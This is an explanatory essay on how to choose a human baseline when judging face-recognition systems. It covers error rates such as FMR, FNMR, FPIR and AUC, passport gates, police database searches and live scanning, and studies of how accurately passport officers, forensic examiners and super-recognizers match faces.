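# Choosing the right human baseline when judging whether AI decisions are acceptable

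## Human baselines and how face-matching errors are counted

People who build or buy an AI system often defend it by saying that it is as accurate as a person. This claim compares the system with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people or of a process run by people. A system that performs as well as the baseline has reached parity with it. Face matching, which means deciding whether two images show the same person, is a good main example because researchers have measured both people and algorithms at it in detail.

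No test could show a claim comparing the accuracy of face-matching software with that of a person to be wrong until the claim specifies the person, the task and the errors that count. At a border, the person might be a passer-by with no training, a passport officer late in a shift, or a forensic examiner who can spend days on one pair of photographs. The task might be comparing a traveller with one passport photograph or finding that traveller among millions of photographs on file. The type of error matters because a guard who waves everyone through never turns away an honest traveller but also never stops an impostor.

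The claim should also state the conditions of the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that answer questions about pictures, argues that a human score cannot support a comparison between model and people without its protocol, such as how long each picture stayed on the screen and whether people read the question before or after seeing it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, lists details to report that would suit face matching just as well. Under this standard, a developer that cites a human baseline should give the number of people, their qualifications, how it recruited them, the conditions under which they worked, and any important difference between their test and the AI's.

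### One pair of images or a whole gallery

One-to-one matching means deciding whether two images show the same person, as a passport gate does. HDIAC (2020), an information centre of the US Department of Defense, said in a webinar that the gate's software compares a live picture of the traveller with the picture on the passport's chip and needs no central database. A false acceptance at the gate is a problem for border security, while a false rejection causes the traveller some inconvenience.

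One-to-many search compares one image with a gallery, a set of known faces. If a shop's camera films a thief whom nobody recognises, British police can compare a still from the footage with about 19 million photographs taken of people detained at police stations, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software. The software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. A trained operator compares the candidates with the still by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it and considers the other evidence.

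A watchlist is a gallery of people someone is seeking. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police using live facial recognition compare passers-by on camera in a public place with a watchlist, and the software alerts nearby officers if it finds a possible match.

In a custody search, "as accurate as a person" can refer to the operator's part, which is one-to-one matching repeated down the candidate list, or to whatever the police did before they had the software. It can hardly refer to the whole search, because nobody could look through 19 million photographs by hand during an inquiry. Searching and one-to-one matching are, formally, closely related tasks. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003), in work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public benchmarks of face recognition, showed that one-to-one matching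 is the watchlist task with a gallery of one.

### From two images to a decision

The software first finds and aligns the face in each image. A neural network trained on very large numbers of faces then converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. The software compares the two templates to produce a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Grother (2026) describes this sequence in *Face Recognition* and notes that the system's owner chooses the threshold to implement a policy.

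Each developer sets its own scale for the score, which is not a probability. POST describes thresholds between 0 and 1, and gives 0.6 as the value in some live police systems. But Grother shows that two recent algorithms, comparing pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, gave scores of 6803.72 and 0.4118, and both count as strong matches. A threshold of 0.6 can therefore be interpreted only if one knows which algorithm it belongs to.

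Ten invented pairs, five of each kind, are enough to show what the threshold does.

| Pair | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Same person | 0.95 | Match | Match | Match |
| 2 | Same person | 0.88 | Match | Match | Match |
| 3 | Same person | 0.81 | Match | Match | Match |
| 4 | Same person | 0.67 | Match | Match | **Missed match** |
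| 5 | Same person | 0.52 | Match | **Missed match** | **Missed match** |
| 6 | Different people | 0.74 | **False match** | **False match** | No match |
| 7 | Different people | 0.58 | **False match** | No match | No match |
| 8 | Different people | 0.41 | No match | No match | No match |
| 9 | Different people | 0.33 | No match | No match | No match |
| 10 | Different people | 0.12 | No match | No match | No match |

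At a threshold of 0.50, the algorithm identifies all five same-person pairs but also makes two false matches. At 0.60, it makes one false match and misses pair 5. At 0.80, it makes no false matches but misses pairs 4 and 5. No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because pair 6 shows two different people but scores higher than two of the same-person pairs.

All three thresholds give eight right answers out of ten, so "80% accurate" would describe three settings that a border agency would regard as quite different. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Grother said that nobody can state the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm as a single percentage, because describing it takes two error rates.

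Suppose a passport officer judges the same ten pairs and makes one mistake of each kind, so the officer is also 80% accurate. With the threshold at 0.60, the algorithm makes as many errors of each kind as the officer. If the owner changes the policy and sets the threshold at 0.80, the same algorithm makes fewer false matches than the officer but misses more genuine ones. Whether that is good enough depends on which mistake matters more at that border.

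### The error measures as fractions

Five measures recur in the literature on people and algorithms. Each of them is a fraction.

| Measure | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons between different people wrongly called a match | All comparisons between different people |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of one person with themselves wrongly called different | All comparisons of one person with themselves |
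| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone | All searches for people absent from the gallery |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Searches for people present in the gallery that return the right person | All searches for people present in the gallery |
| AUC | Cases in which a same-person pair scores higher than a different-person pair | All ways of setting a same-person pair beside a different-person pair |

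In the invented example, at a threshold of 0.80, the FMR is 0/5 and the FNMR is 2/5. Both rates apply unchanged to people. An officer who accepts an impostor makes a false match, and one who rejects a passport's rightful holder makes a false non-match.

None of these rates gives the share of reported matches that are wrong, although readers often take them that way. Imagine that 10,000 people walk past a live police camera and that ten of them are on the watchlist. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most live deployments, in College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022). At 0.1%, about ten of the 9,990 people who are not on the list will set off an alert. If the TPIR is 80%, there will be eight correct alerts. More than half of all the alerts are then wrong, even though the system erred on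 only one innocent passer-by in a thousand. (The College divides by everyone who passes the camera, and not only by those absent from the watchlist. In a crowd like this one the difference is negligible.)

TPIR is the harder rate to measure in the field because nobody records when the system misses a wanted person. The College of Policing's solution is to put known people, such as police staff, on a test watchlist and count how often the system identifies them as they pass. Similarly, a border officer who accepts a convincing impostor usually never finds out, so an agency's list of known mistakes will understate its officers' FMR.

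FPIR depends on the size of the gallery as well as on the threshold, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) accordingly writes it as FPIR(N, T), for N enrolled people and threshold T. If a search were nothing more than N independent comparisons, each with the same FMR, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With a gallery of one, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) equals the false match rate (FMR), the special case that Grother and colleagues identified. At an FMR of one in a million, a gallery of 1,000 people gives an FPIR of about 0.1%. A gallery of 19 million would produce about 19 false matches per search on average, so almost every search for someone not in the gallery would return a match. These figures are only a rough guide, because real comparisons are not independent and some algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery. Still, an error rate measured at a passport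 gate cannot be used as the error rate of a database search.

Police who want leads can also skip the threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, say eight. Every search then returns eight faces, even when the right person isn't in the gallery, so the algorithm's FPIR is 100%, as Grother points out. The false positives that matter here are the ones the human reviewer accepts, so the useful error rate is that of the algorithm and reviewer combined. TPIR depends on the length of the list, because a suspect ranked sixth counts as found on a list of eight but missed on a list of five.

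AUC is short for "area under the ROC curve". For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of same-person pairs the algorithm accepts against the share of different-person pairs it accepts. The area under it equals the fraction in the table above, with a tie counting as half. The ten invented pairs give 25 combinations of one same-person pair and one different-person pair. The same-person pair has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

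This measure suits experiments with people because viewers differ in how certain they must be before they say "same". If viewers rate their confidence, researchers can treat the ratings as scores and compare viewers with each other, or with an algorithm, without first making them all equally cautious.

AUC leaves out the threshold, and therefore the error rates that travellers and suspects will face. A second algorithm that scored one different-person pair above three of the five same-person pairs, and otherwise got the order right, would also have an AUC of 22/25. But to avoid every false match, it would have to miss three genuine pairs, where the first algorithm misses two. Differences at the strict end of the scale matter because owners often choose thresholds with a very low FMR. Grother cites Apple's figure of about one in a million for Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones. A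 perfect AUC on a few dozen pairs of photographs, whether achieved by a person or an algorithm, provides almost no information about errors that rare.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Most people think they are good with faces, and they are right about friends and relatives. Burton (2024) explains in *Face Perception* that people recognise those they know with little effort, even in very poor images. People are much worse at matching two photographs of a stranger. Young and Burton (2018), in *Are We Face Experts?*, define unfamiliar faces as those the viewer has never or very rarely encountered.

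Unfamiliar faces are harder to match than familiar ones because one person's appearance varies so much between photographs. Lighting, angle, expression, age and the camera all alter the image. Somebody who knows the face can recognise it across these changes, but a viewer who doesn't cannot easily tell whether a difference comes from the pictures or from the people. According to Young and Burton, the typical mistake is to take differences between images for differences in identity, which in a matching test produces a false non-match. The opposite mistake arises because two strangers can look alike. Burton therefore describes face recognition as a double problem of telling people together and telling people apart. These mistakes don't depend on memory, since both images stay in view during a matching task. An officer who compares a passport photograph with a traveller is doing much the same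 task, with a live face in place of one photograph.

Automatic face recognition normally takes over decisions that people who do not know the faces would otherwise make, as Burton notes, and checks on photo identity documents are the obvious case. How easily a traveller's sister would recognise him does not show how well an officer would check his passport. Police work has some exceptions, such as a constable who recognises a man on CCTV because she has arrested him before. Grother lists images of people we know well among the cases in which humans may still do better than software. But an operator reviewing a candidate list, like an officer at a passport desk, is nearly always looking at strangers, so the human error rates for both tasks have to come from tests with unfamiliar faces.

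## Choosing which person or process to compare with

Even when a test uses only unfamiliar faces, the human score depends heavily on who takes it. The table lists seven possible human baselines for judging a face-matching system. One is the current process, meaning everything now used to make the decision, including staff, tools, checks and appeals.

| Human baseline | Question it answers | What speaks for it | How it misleads |
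| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An average untrained person | Does the system do better than a member of the public? | Researchers can recruit large samples cheaply and repeat the test | Members of the public seldom make the decision, and the average shifts with the population |
| The staff who decide now | Would mistakes become rarer if the system took over this judgment? | The system would be doing these people's work | The staff may be bad at it, and a quiet test room is unlike a shift |
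| A trained specialist | Does the system reach the profession's own standard? | It shows what training, method and time can achieve | Specialists are often too few and too slow for routine checks |
| The best available individual | How well can any person do this? | It shows how much information the images contain | A top score is partly luck, and one person cannot staff a border |
| A panel that pools its judgments | How well could several people do together? | Separate mistakes partly cancel out | Costs multiply, and mistakes that all the members share remain |
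| The current process as a whole | Would travellers or suspects fare better or worse? | It includes the checks and appeals that catch mistakes | Many of its mistakes never come to light, and it may be needlessly poor |
| A legal ideal, such as a competent and careful person | Would the law tolerate this conduct in a person? | People already owe this standard to each other | It has no measured error rate |

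"The average person" can mean different baselines, depending on who is counted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing general AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that the whole world population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so it may be easier for AI to match than a sample of educated, healthy people. A system could therefore match the world average but fall short of the average for adults with an upper secondary education.

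The best individual is the baseline most affected by luck. Suppose 100 equally able people each judge 20 pairs of faces and are right 80% of the time. Any one of them has about a 1.2% chance (0.8^20) of getting every pair right. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 69%, even though that person is no better than the others. Some people, called super-recognizers, do have exceptional natural ability with faces. But there is no definitive figure for how much better they are than average people, according to *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*.

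The remedy is to choose people using one set of tests and measure their performance on another. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) gave three tests to 1,600 Australian police officers, recruited 38 super-recognizers and gave those 38 ten more tests. The group did 20% better than controls in laboratory tests, although performance varied among its members.

A legal ideal, such as the careful and competent driver, has no error rate that can be measured. A court can decide whether a motorist met that standard, or whether a constable had reasonable grounds for an arrest, but the reasonable constable is hypothetical and can't be tested on 100 pairs of photographs. The ideal is therefore useful for judging how an agency set up and supervised its system, but much less useful for setting an error rate for the system to match.

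### What would happen otherwise

An agency can narrow the table down in four steps.

1. Write down the decision, including who acts on it and what then happens to the person concerned.
2. Ask what would happen to the same people if the agency did not deploy the system.
3. Identify who or what would then be in charge.
4. Ask whether the agency could afford a better human arrangement.

Comparing the system with whatever would otherwise make the decisions shows how much deploying it improves them. Judging whether the system is acceptable means comparing it with the best human arrangement the agency could afford, which shows how many of the remaining errors the agency could have avoided.

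Suppose that the staff who review police leads now pick out an innocent person in 10 of every 100 cases. A new system would do so in 8, and for the same money, staff chosen for their skill with faces would do so in 4. The force could truthfully say that the system reduces errors, but it could not tell the eight innocent people that their treatment was necessary for catching criminals, because the skilled staff would have spared half of them. However, if the force is never going to reorganise its staff, rejecting the system means that ten innocent people are picked out instead of eight. An agency therefore needs to compare a system with both current practice and the best alternative it could afford, and some uses require the system to do more than match either.

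Without the word "affordable", the fourth step would amount to a demand for perfection, because anyone can imagine a panel of experts at every desk. The price of the system is a reasonable first budget for the human arrangement, since the agency could spend that money on people instead. The arrangement also has to be able to handle the workload.

### An airport gate in place of an officer

The decision at the gate is whether the traveller is the person in the passport and may go through. Without the gate, an officer at a desk would decide, so the officers who work there now are the baseline for face matching. At German airports they would be Federal Police officers. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports that these officers are also prone to errors in face matching and differ substantially from one another.

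Officers' working conditions are part of the baseline. Grother considers software far better than people at matching strangers, especially when the person doing the matching is tired, untrained, short of time (as at a border) or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group. A test of rested officers with no queue would overstate how well they perform at the desk. Untrained volunteers might be a cheap substitute for officers, since *Super-recognizers* cites studies in which professionals trained to verify identities did no better than students on tasks similar to the professionals' daily work. An agency would still have to check that this holds for its own staff.

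Comparing the gate with the officer is only part of the job, because the gate does not work alone. Suppose that it sends every traveller it rejects to an officer. An impostor then gets in if the gate accepts him, or if the gate rejects him and the officer accepts him:

impostors admitted = gate's FMR + (1 − gate's FMR) × officer's FMR.

Suppose the officer accepts 10% of impostors, the gate accepts 1%, and the officer checks everyone the gate rejects. The airport then admits 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9%, of impostors. This is slightly more than the 10% it admitted with the officer alone, even though the gate's error rate on impostors is a tenth of the officer's. Honest travellers benefit, because they are now turned away only if both the gate and the officer make a mistake.

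This calculation assumes that the officer treats a traveller whom the gate has rejected like any other. An officer who knows about the rejection and has more time should do better, and if that officer accepts only 2% of impostors, the total falls to about 3%. The result therefore depends on who works at the second desk, which is also where better staffing looks most practical. The 38 people whom Dunn and colleagues selected made up 2.4% of the officers tested. An agency that found a similar share could not put a super-recognizer at every desk, but it might put one at the desk for doubtful cases, with or without a gate. In *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016) tested four such officers in London and called this kind of recruitment and allocation efficient.

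### A database search that produces leads

Detectives who have a picture of an unknown suspect must decide whom, if anyone, to investigate. British police forces run more than 25,000 searches a month on their national database, according to a government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

Without the search, a constable might recognise the suspect, or a force might show the picture to its super-recognizers. A witness might look through a mugbook (an album of police photographs), but *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification* notes that such searches tend to produce fewer correct identifications because witnesses see so many pictures. Often nobody would name a suspect and the inquiry would stop. The baseline for improvement is therefore the current process as a whole, measured by the share of cases that end with a correct lead, a wrong lead or no lead.

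The factsheet reports that the software found the right person in 99% of searches when that person was in the database. That figure is for the software alone, and there is no human figure to compare it with because nobody could search the database by hand.

Face recognition software may also wrongly implicate different people than detectives would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a surveillance photograph. It attributes such failures both to the model and to people who did not follow effective procedures. Detectives without software also pursue the wrong people, but mostly people whom a witness, an officer or other evidence has already connected with the crime, whereas a face recognition search can turn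 up anyone whose photograph is on file. Police forces should therefore record who is wrongly implicated as well as how many wrong leads there are.

The right baseline changes again if the police already use software. The factsheet says that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has bought a new algorithm for the national database after tests found that the existing one was, in limited circumstances, more likely to return wrong candidates from some demographic groups. Without the new algorithm, the police would keep using the old one, so the baseline for improvement is the old algorithm with the same operators. A supplier that compared its product with unaided people would be choosing a baseline that is easier to beat.

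The obvious human improvement to the fourth step is a better reviewer. The super-recognizers in the Australian study equalled or surpassed the forensic specialists who now identify faces for the police. If a unit of 38 handled 25,000 searches a month, each member would review about 660, or 30 per working day. Whether that is feasible depends on how long a careful review takes, which a police force could measure in a short trial.

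### Live scanning of a street crowd

Live scanning is used to decide which passers-by the police should approach. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Without the cameras, nobody would have compared this crowd with a watchlist. The police would probably have made some of these arrests anyway, so the improvement is smaller than 173 arrests.

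The nearest human predecessor is someone who has seen a picture of a wanted person and watches for them. *Search efforts and face recognition* describes simulated searches in which people seldom spotted a mock missing or wanted person, partly because most thought an encounter unlikely and paid little attention. In the real-life version of the task, searchers did better if the researchers had told them that the chance of an encounter was high. But watching for one person is very different from checking everyone in a street against a watchlist. The factsheet gives the software's test results for a watchlist of 10,000 images.

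In slides from June 2026, Grother puts human capacity at roughly 5,000 faces, cautions that it varies, and contrasts it with software that can search a gallery of any size given enough computers. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) gives the same figure as an estimate of how many faces a person already knows, which doesn't show that an officer could memorise half of the 10,000-image watchlist. The researchers asked 25 students to list everyone whose face they knew, spending an hour on personal acquaintances and another on famous people. Extending the trend to the point where the students would run out of names gave an average of 944 faces. The students then looked at photographs of 3,441 public figures and recognised 4.62 of them for every one they had recalled. Scaling up the lists by this ratio gave 4,240 faces, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000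 because they wanted only the right order of magnitude. The estimates for individual students all fell between 1,000 and 10,000.

A police force cannot use Jenkins and colleagues' figure of 5,000 faces to judge whether its cameras recognise faces as well as people do. The figure counts faces that people have learned over a lifetime, such as those of relatives, teachers and actors, and the study set aside the question of how many faces a person *could* know. A police watchlist consists largely of strangers, and the police review it before each deployment and destroy it afterwards. An officer could presumably learn far fewer than 5,000 strangers' faces from photographs for one afternoon. The figure also does not show how often someone who knows 5,000 faces mistakes a passer-by for one of them.

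A human baseline becomes more realistic as the watchlist gets shorter. Grother gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and 10,000 visitors a day, where a false match rate of one in a million produces about five false positives daily. A long-serving doorman might know 500 cheats by sight, so the casino could test the doorman and the software on the same visitors. The result would not apply to a list twenty times as long.

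Two comparisons still make sense for street scanning. The first applies to the officer's check after an alert. The officer compares the passer-by with the watchlist picture, which is ordinary one-to-one matching, so the usual baselines apply. The second comparison is with no scanning at all. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were very few for a crowd of that size, but none would have occurred without the cameras.

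Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false facial recognition alert. According to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the law firm CMS's account of the case he later brought, the system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. An officer who knew the brother might have made the same mistake. But Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court had to consider whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to be lawful. The case did not depend on how often people or cameras make mistakes, and the court upheld the policy in April 2026.

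If a human baseline is not feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to give and justify another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts. A police force could do the same by comparing its cameras with the previous system and with no scanning. It could also compare them with a cheaper human option, such as a few skilled officers with a short list, posted where they have reason to expect someone on it. The officers would find fewer wanted people than the cameras but would also check far fewer passers-by. Deciding whether the extra arrests justify scanning everyone requires weighing benefits against harms, and knowing that the cameras are as accurate as a person does not help with that.

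### Naming the baseline before the test

Suppose a passport gate's software accepts 15% of impostors in a test, while untrained people accept 30%, passport officers 25%, forensic examiners 10% and the best single examiner none. The vendor can truthfully say that the software accepts half as many impostors as untrained people do. A critic can truthfully reply that it accepts 50% more than forensic examiners do, and that one examiner accepted none. Either side could strengthen its case by changing the test conditions, for example by giving the officers five seconds per pair of faces or the examiners a week.

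Kang and colleagues examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that work with images. Of these reports, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the people tested.

If the parties name the baseline before anyone has seen a score, neither can choose it to suit the result. They have to specify the people, the conditions, the errors that count and the result that would amount to parity. They also have to specify the summary figure, because a group's mean score can differ greatly from its best member's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification when the human figure is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's.

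Naming the baseline early does not stop a vendor from choosing a weak one, since anyone can look up which groups did badly in earlier studies. The agency that will answer for the errors, not the vendor, should therefore choose the baseline by following the four steps. For the gate, the agency might commit to testing 60 officers, drawn at random from the rota, in the last two hours of a shift, with actors carrying other people's passports among the travellers. The gate and its second desk would pass if together they admitted fewer of the actors than the officers did and turned away no more honest travellers.

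## Measuring how accurately people match faces

Before running a test like the one at the gate, an agency can check researchers' existing measurements. Human scores on face-matching tests range from below 50% to nearly 100%. They depend on the photographs as well as the people, so the most useful comparisons are between groups who took the same test.

### Untrained people

The standard measure is the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Burton, White and McNeill published in 2010. Its short version has 40 pairs of front-facing photographs, and in half of the pairs both photographs show the same person. The photographs were taken a few minutes apart with different cameras, so nobody has aged or changed their hair. Even under these nearly ideal conditions, the average score is 81.3%, so people get almost one answer in five wrong.

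Researchers often treat 81.3% as the normal accuracy for the general population. According to Robertson and colleagues, the figure comes from 194 trainees at a British police college, with an average age of 26. The 1,600 Australian police officers whom Dunn and colleagues screened scored higher on average, although their scores on two other face tests were ordinary. A vendor who quotes 81.3% as the accuracy of "the average person" is therefore quoting the accuracy of one group of young police trainees.

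Scores fall when the photographs vary more. The Models Face Matching Test has 90 pairs of pictures of male models, whose hair, clothes and lighting change from one photo shoot to the next. Robertson and colleagues report that 54 students averaged 73.6%. For *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) assembled 160 pairs of photographs of men to reflect the ethnic mix of London. Thirty people tried out the pairs and averaged 64%. They were right 97% of the time on the easiest pair and 23% on the hardest. Since only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people, answering "same" every time would have scored 90%.

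People do no better when they have to find a face in a line-up. In *Super‐recognisers in Action*, Bobak, Hancock and Bate (2015) gave 20 ordinary viewers 80 trials, each showing a video still of a man above ten photographs. He was among the ten in half of the trials. The viewers picked him out in 81% of the line-ups that included him, and picked somebody in 35% of those that did not. As search results, these figures would be a TPIR of 81% and an FPIR of 35%, with a gallery of only ten.

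Matching a face to a photograph is not easy even when the person is physically present. Bobak and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kemp, Towell and Pike sent shoppers with photo credit cards to experienced supermarket cashiers. The cashiers accepted 64% of the cards that showed another person who resembled the shopper, and 34% of those that showed someone who did not. They knew that a study was under way.

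### Passport staff

Passport officers compare faces for a living, and most of those in the best-known study had also taken a short course in face matching. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Students posing as applicants walked up to the desks of 30 officers and handed over cards with code numbers. Each officer typed the number into a laptop, which showed a photograph for ten seconds, either of that student a few days earlier or of another student who looked similar. The students did not know which photograph appeared, so their behaviour could not reveal whether it matched.

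The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs (their FNMR) and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones (their FMR). A real impostor would probably have fooled them more often, because the researchers had to choose each lookalike from only 17 students of the same sex, while a criminal can search among more people.

The officers had spent an average of eight years and seven months in the job, and some more than twenty years, but White and colleagues found no relationship between length of service and accuracy on any of their three tests. They suggest that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right and so have little chance to improve.

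Two years later the researchers ran a second test with new photographs of the same students. This time 27 officers and 38 students from the university compared 84 pairs on a screen, at their own pace. Some pairs showed a new photograph beside one from two years before, and others showed it beside an official photo ID. Overall, the participants were right on 71% of the same-person pairs and 89% of the different-person pairs. The FNMR was therefore 29% and the FMR about 11%, whereas in the live test the FMR was the higher of the two. An officer's error rates thus depend partly on the photographs, and an agency whose customers carry ten-year-old passports cannot rely on rates from a test with recent ones.

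The officers took much longer than the students but did not do significantly better overall. They did better only at recognising the same person in a new photograph and an official ID. On the Glasgow test, 30 officers scored 79.2%, not significantly different from the police trainees' 81.3%.

In other studies, passport officers outperformed novices. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) cites one with 204 participants that tested passport issuance officers. Mueller and colleagues cite another, of German passport officers, in which those who had served longest did worst among the officers. The Sydney study did not find that years in the job help either.

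Individual officers differed from one another much more than officers differed from students. In White and colleagues' study, some officers got everything right, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%. Some of this spread is luck, since each officer in the live test saw only about 13 mismatched photographs. But White and colleagues cite evidence that people who take the same test repeatedly get similar scores, so much of the spread must reflect ability.

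### Examiners and super-recognizers

Forensic facial examiners are professionals trained to compare faces slowly and methodically, often for court cases. Super-recognizers owe their accuracy to natural ability. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. The researchers recruited seven super-recognizers from people who had contacted their laboratory believing they were exceptional, and who had then scored at least 95% on the Glasgow test. The scores for examiners and students came from earlier experiments.

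One test used 40 pairs of pictures, showing bodies as well as faces, that face recognition algorithms had failed on. Another imitated the work of passport staff who review search results. Each of its 180 trials showed a passport photograph above eight others, which software had picked from the whole Australian passport database as the most similar. In half the trials, one of the eight showed the same person. For adults, that photograph was typically ten years older. Viewers had 18 seconds to choose a face or say that the person was absent.

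The table also gives results from two tests for forensic practitioners. Towler and colleagues report the first, a proficiency test that European forensic institutes held in 2018. Meiklejohn, Wong and colleagues (2026) report the second in *Global interlaboratory study*. Participants in the second test included facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons than examiners, for example to produce investigative leads.

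| Test | Untrained people | Forensic practitioners | Super-recognizers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard pair test | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Candidate-list test | 46% | 69% | 76% |
| European proficiency test, 2018 (AUC) | 0.762 | 0.910 | 0.880 |
| Interlaboratory study, 2026 (AUC) | 0.867 | 0.943 | Not tested |

The students scored 46% on the candidate-list test, below the 50% they would have scored by answering "absent" every time, since the right person was missing from half of the lists.

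One super-recognizer could not finish every test, and the published statistics imply that only six took the hard pair test. Six is still enough to show that super-recognizers like these do better than students. They scored 15 points higher, and a calculation from the same statistics puts the true gap between about 9 and 21 points. Lucky scores during selection cannot explain the gap, because the super-recognizers had qualified on a different test.

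Six super-recognizers are too few to tell whether super-recognizers or examiners are more accurate. Towler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but their results are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from 2 points in the examiners' favour to 16 points in the super-recognizers'. On the candidate-list test, which only seven examiners took, the range is from 8 points in the examiners' favour to 22 in the super-recognizers'. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the groups are equally good. The sample is also too small to show how common super-recognizers are or how well the next recruit would do.

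Robertson and colleagues' study of London's Metropolitan Police has the same limitation, because the force chose its super-recognizers with a memory test that it does not disclose, so another force could not copy the selection. All four super-recognizers tested did well. As a group, they scored 90.3% on the Models test, against 73.6% for students, and 95.8% on the Glasgow test.

Dunn and colleagues' results varied with how strictly they selected participants. Their full group of 38 had an average across three screening tests at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm. A strict subgroup of 11 scored that high on every test. On the candidate-list test, the strict group averaged 73.4% and the full group 65.4%. In matching selfies with passport photographs, the strict group was as accurate as forensic examiners, but the full group was significantly less accurate. Nobody in either group got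 everything right on either test.

A clear group advantage does not carry over to every member. Bobak and colleagues gave their line-ups to seven super-recognizers, who found the man in 94% of the line-ups that included him and wrongly picked somebody in 8% of those that did not. When each super-recognizer was compared with ordinary viewers, only four of the seven were significantly better.

### Confidence and agreement

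The 2018 proficiency test had more participants: 16 examiners, 37 super-recognizers and 106 novices, most of whom were London police officers with no experience of identifying faces. They judged 20 pairs on an 11-point scale, from extremely strong support for "different people" to extremely strong support for "same person". Towler and colleagues again found no significant difference in accuracy between examiners and super-recognizers. However, in nearly a third of their errors, the super-recognizers were highly confident that two different people were the same, a mistake that could convict an innocent person. The examiners made no errors of this kind. They answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the super-recognizers.

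The finding that examiners made no confident false matches needs the same caution as "no significant difference". Only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people, so the finding is based on 112 judgments. If the true rate of confident false matches were as high as 2.7%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 112.

*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) publishes the answers to each pair in the 2022 edition of a face-matching test, which used photographs of people at different ages. Sixty examiners made 600 judgments of different-person pairs, and five of these were in the top two levels of support for "same person". If even weak leanings the wrong way are counted as errors, the examiners favoured "same" on 19% of the different-person pairs and "different" on 19% of the same-person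 pairs.

The false match rates of 19% for examiners and 14% for passport officers come from different tests, so they don't show that the passport officers are better. The European test used pairs its organisers had chosen to be challenging, while the Sydney officers compared students with photographs taken a few days earlier. Aggadi and colleagues note that tests like the European one may not reflect the range of image quality in real cases, and that one company that runs them warns against using the results to infer examiners' accuracy. Such tests can show that one group did better than another on the same pairs, but not how often examiners err in everyday work.

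Aggadi and colleagues were mainly interested in the words examiners use. For each pair of images, they calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the examiners' pattern of answers would be if the images showed the same person than if they showed different people. One professional scale equates "strong support" with a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. In the European tests, no pair had a ratio above 50, and none in any of the tests they analysed reached 1,000. An examiner can therefore be right about a match and still overstate the evidence for it, an error that an accuracy score does not measure.

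*Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found a similar contrast in confidence between 57 examiners and 13 super-recognizers who had taken part in a 2018 comparison of people and algorithms. On a scale from −3 ("different") to +3 ("same"), the examiners' most common answers were −2 and +2, and the super-recognizers' were −3 and +3. Hahn and colleagues also measured how closely two members of the same group agreed about the same pairs of faces, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Examiners averaged 0.48 and super-recognizers 0.26, so two super-recognizers with equally good scores can still give a detective different answers about the same suspect.

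Agreement was higher in the 2026 interlaboratory study, at a median of 0.66 for 18 practitioners and 0.47 for 16 laypeople. This may be because the pairs were easier, since the images were frontal and fairly standardised. The groups again overlapped in accuracy. The weakest practitioner had an AUC of 0.765, well below the laypeople's average, while the best layperson, at 0.960, beat the average practitioner.

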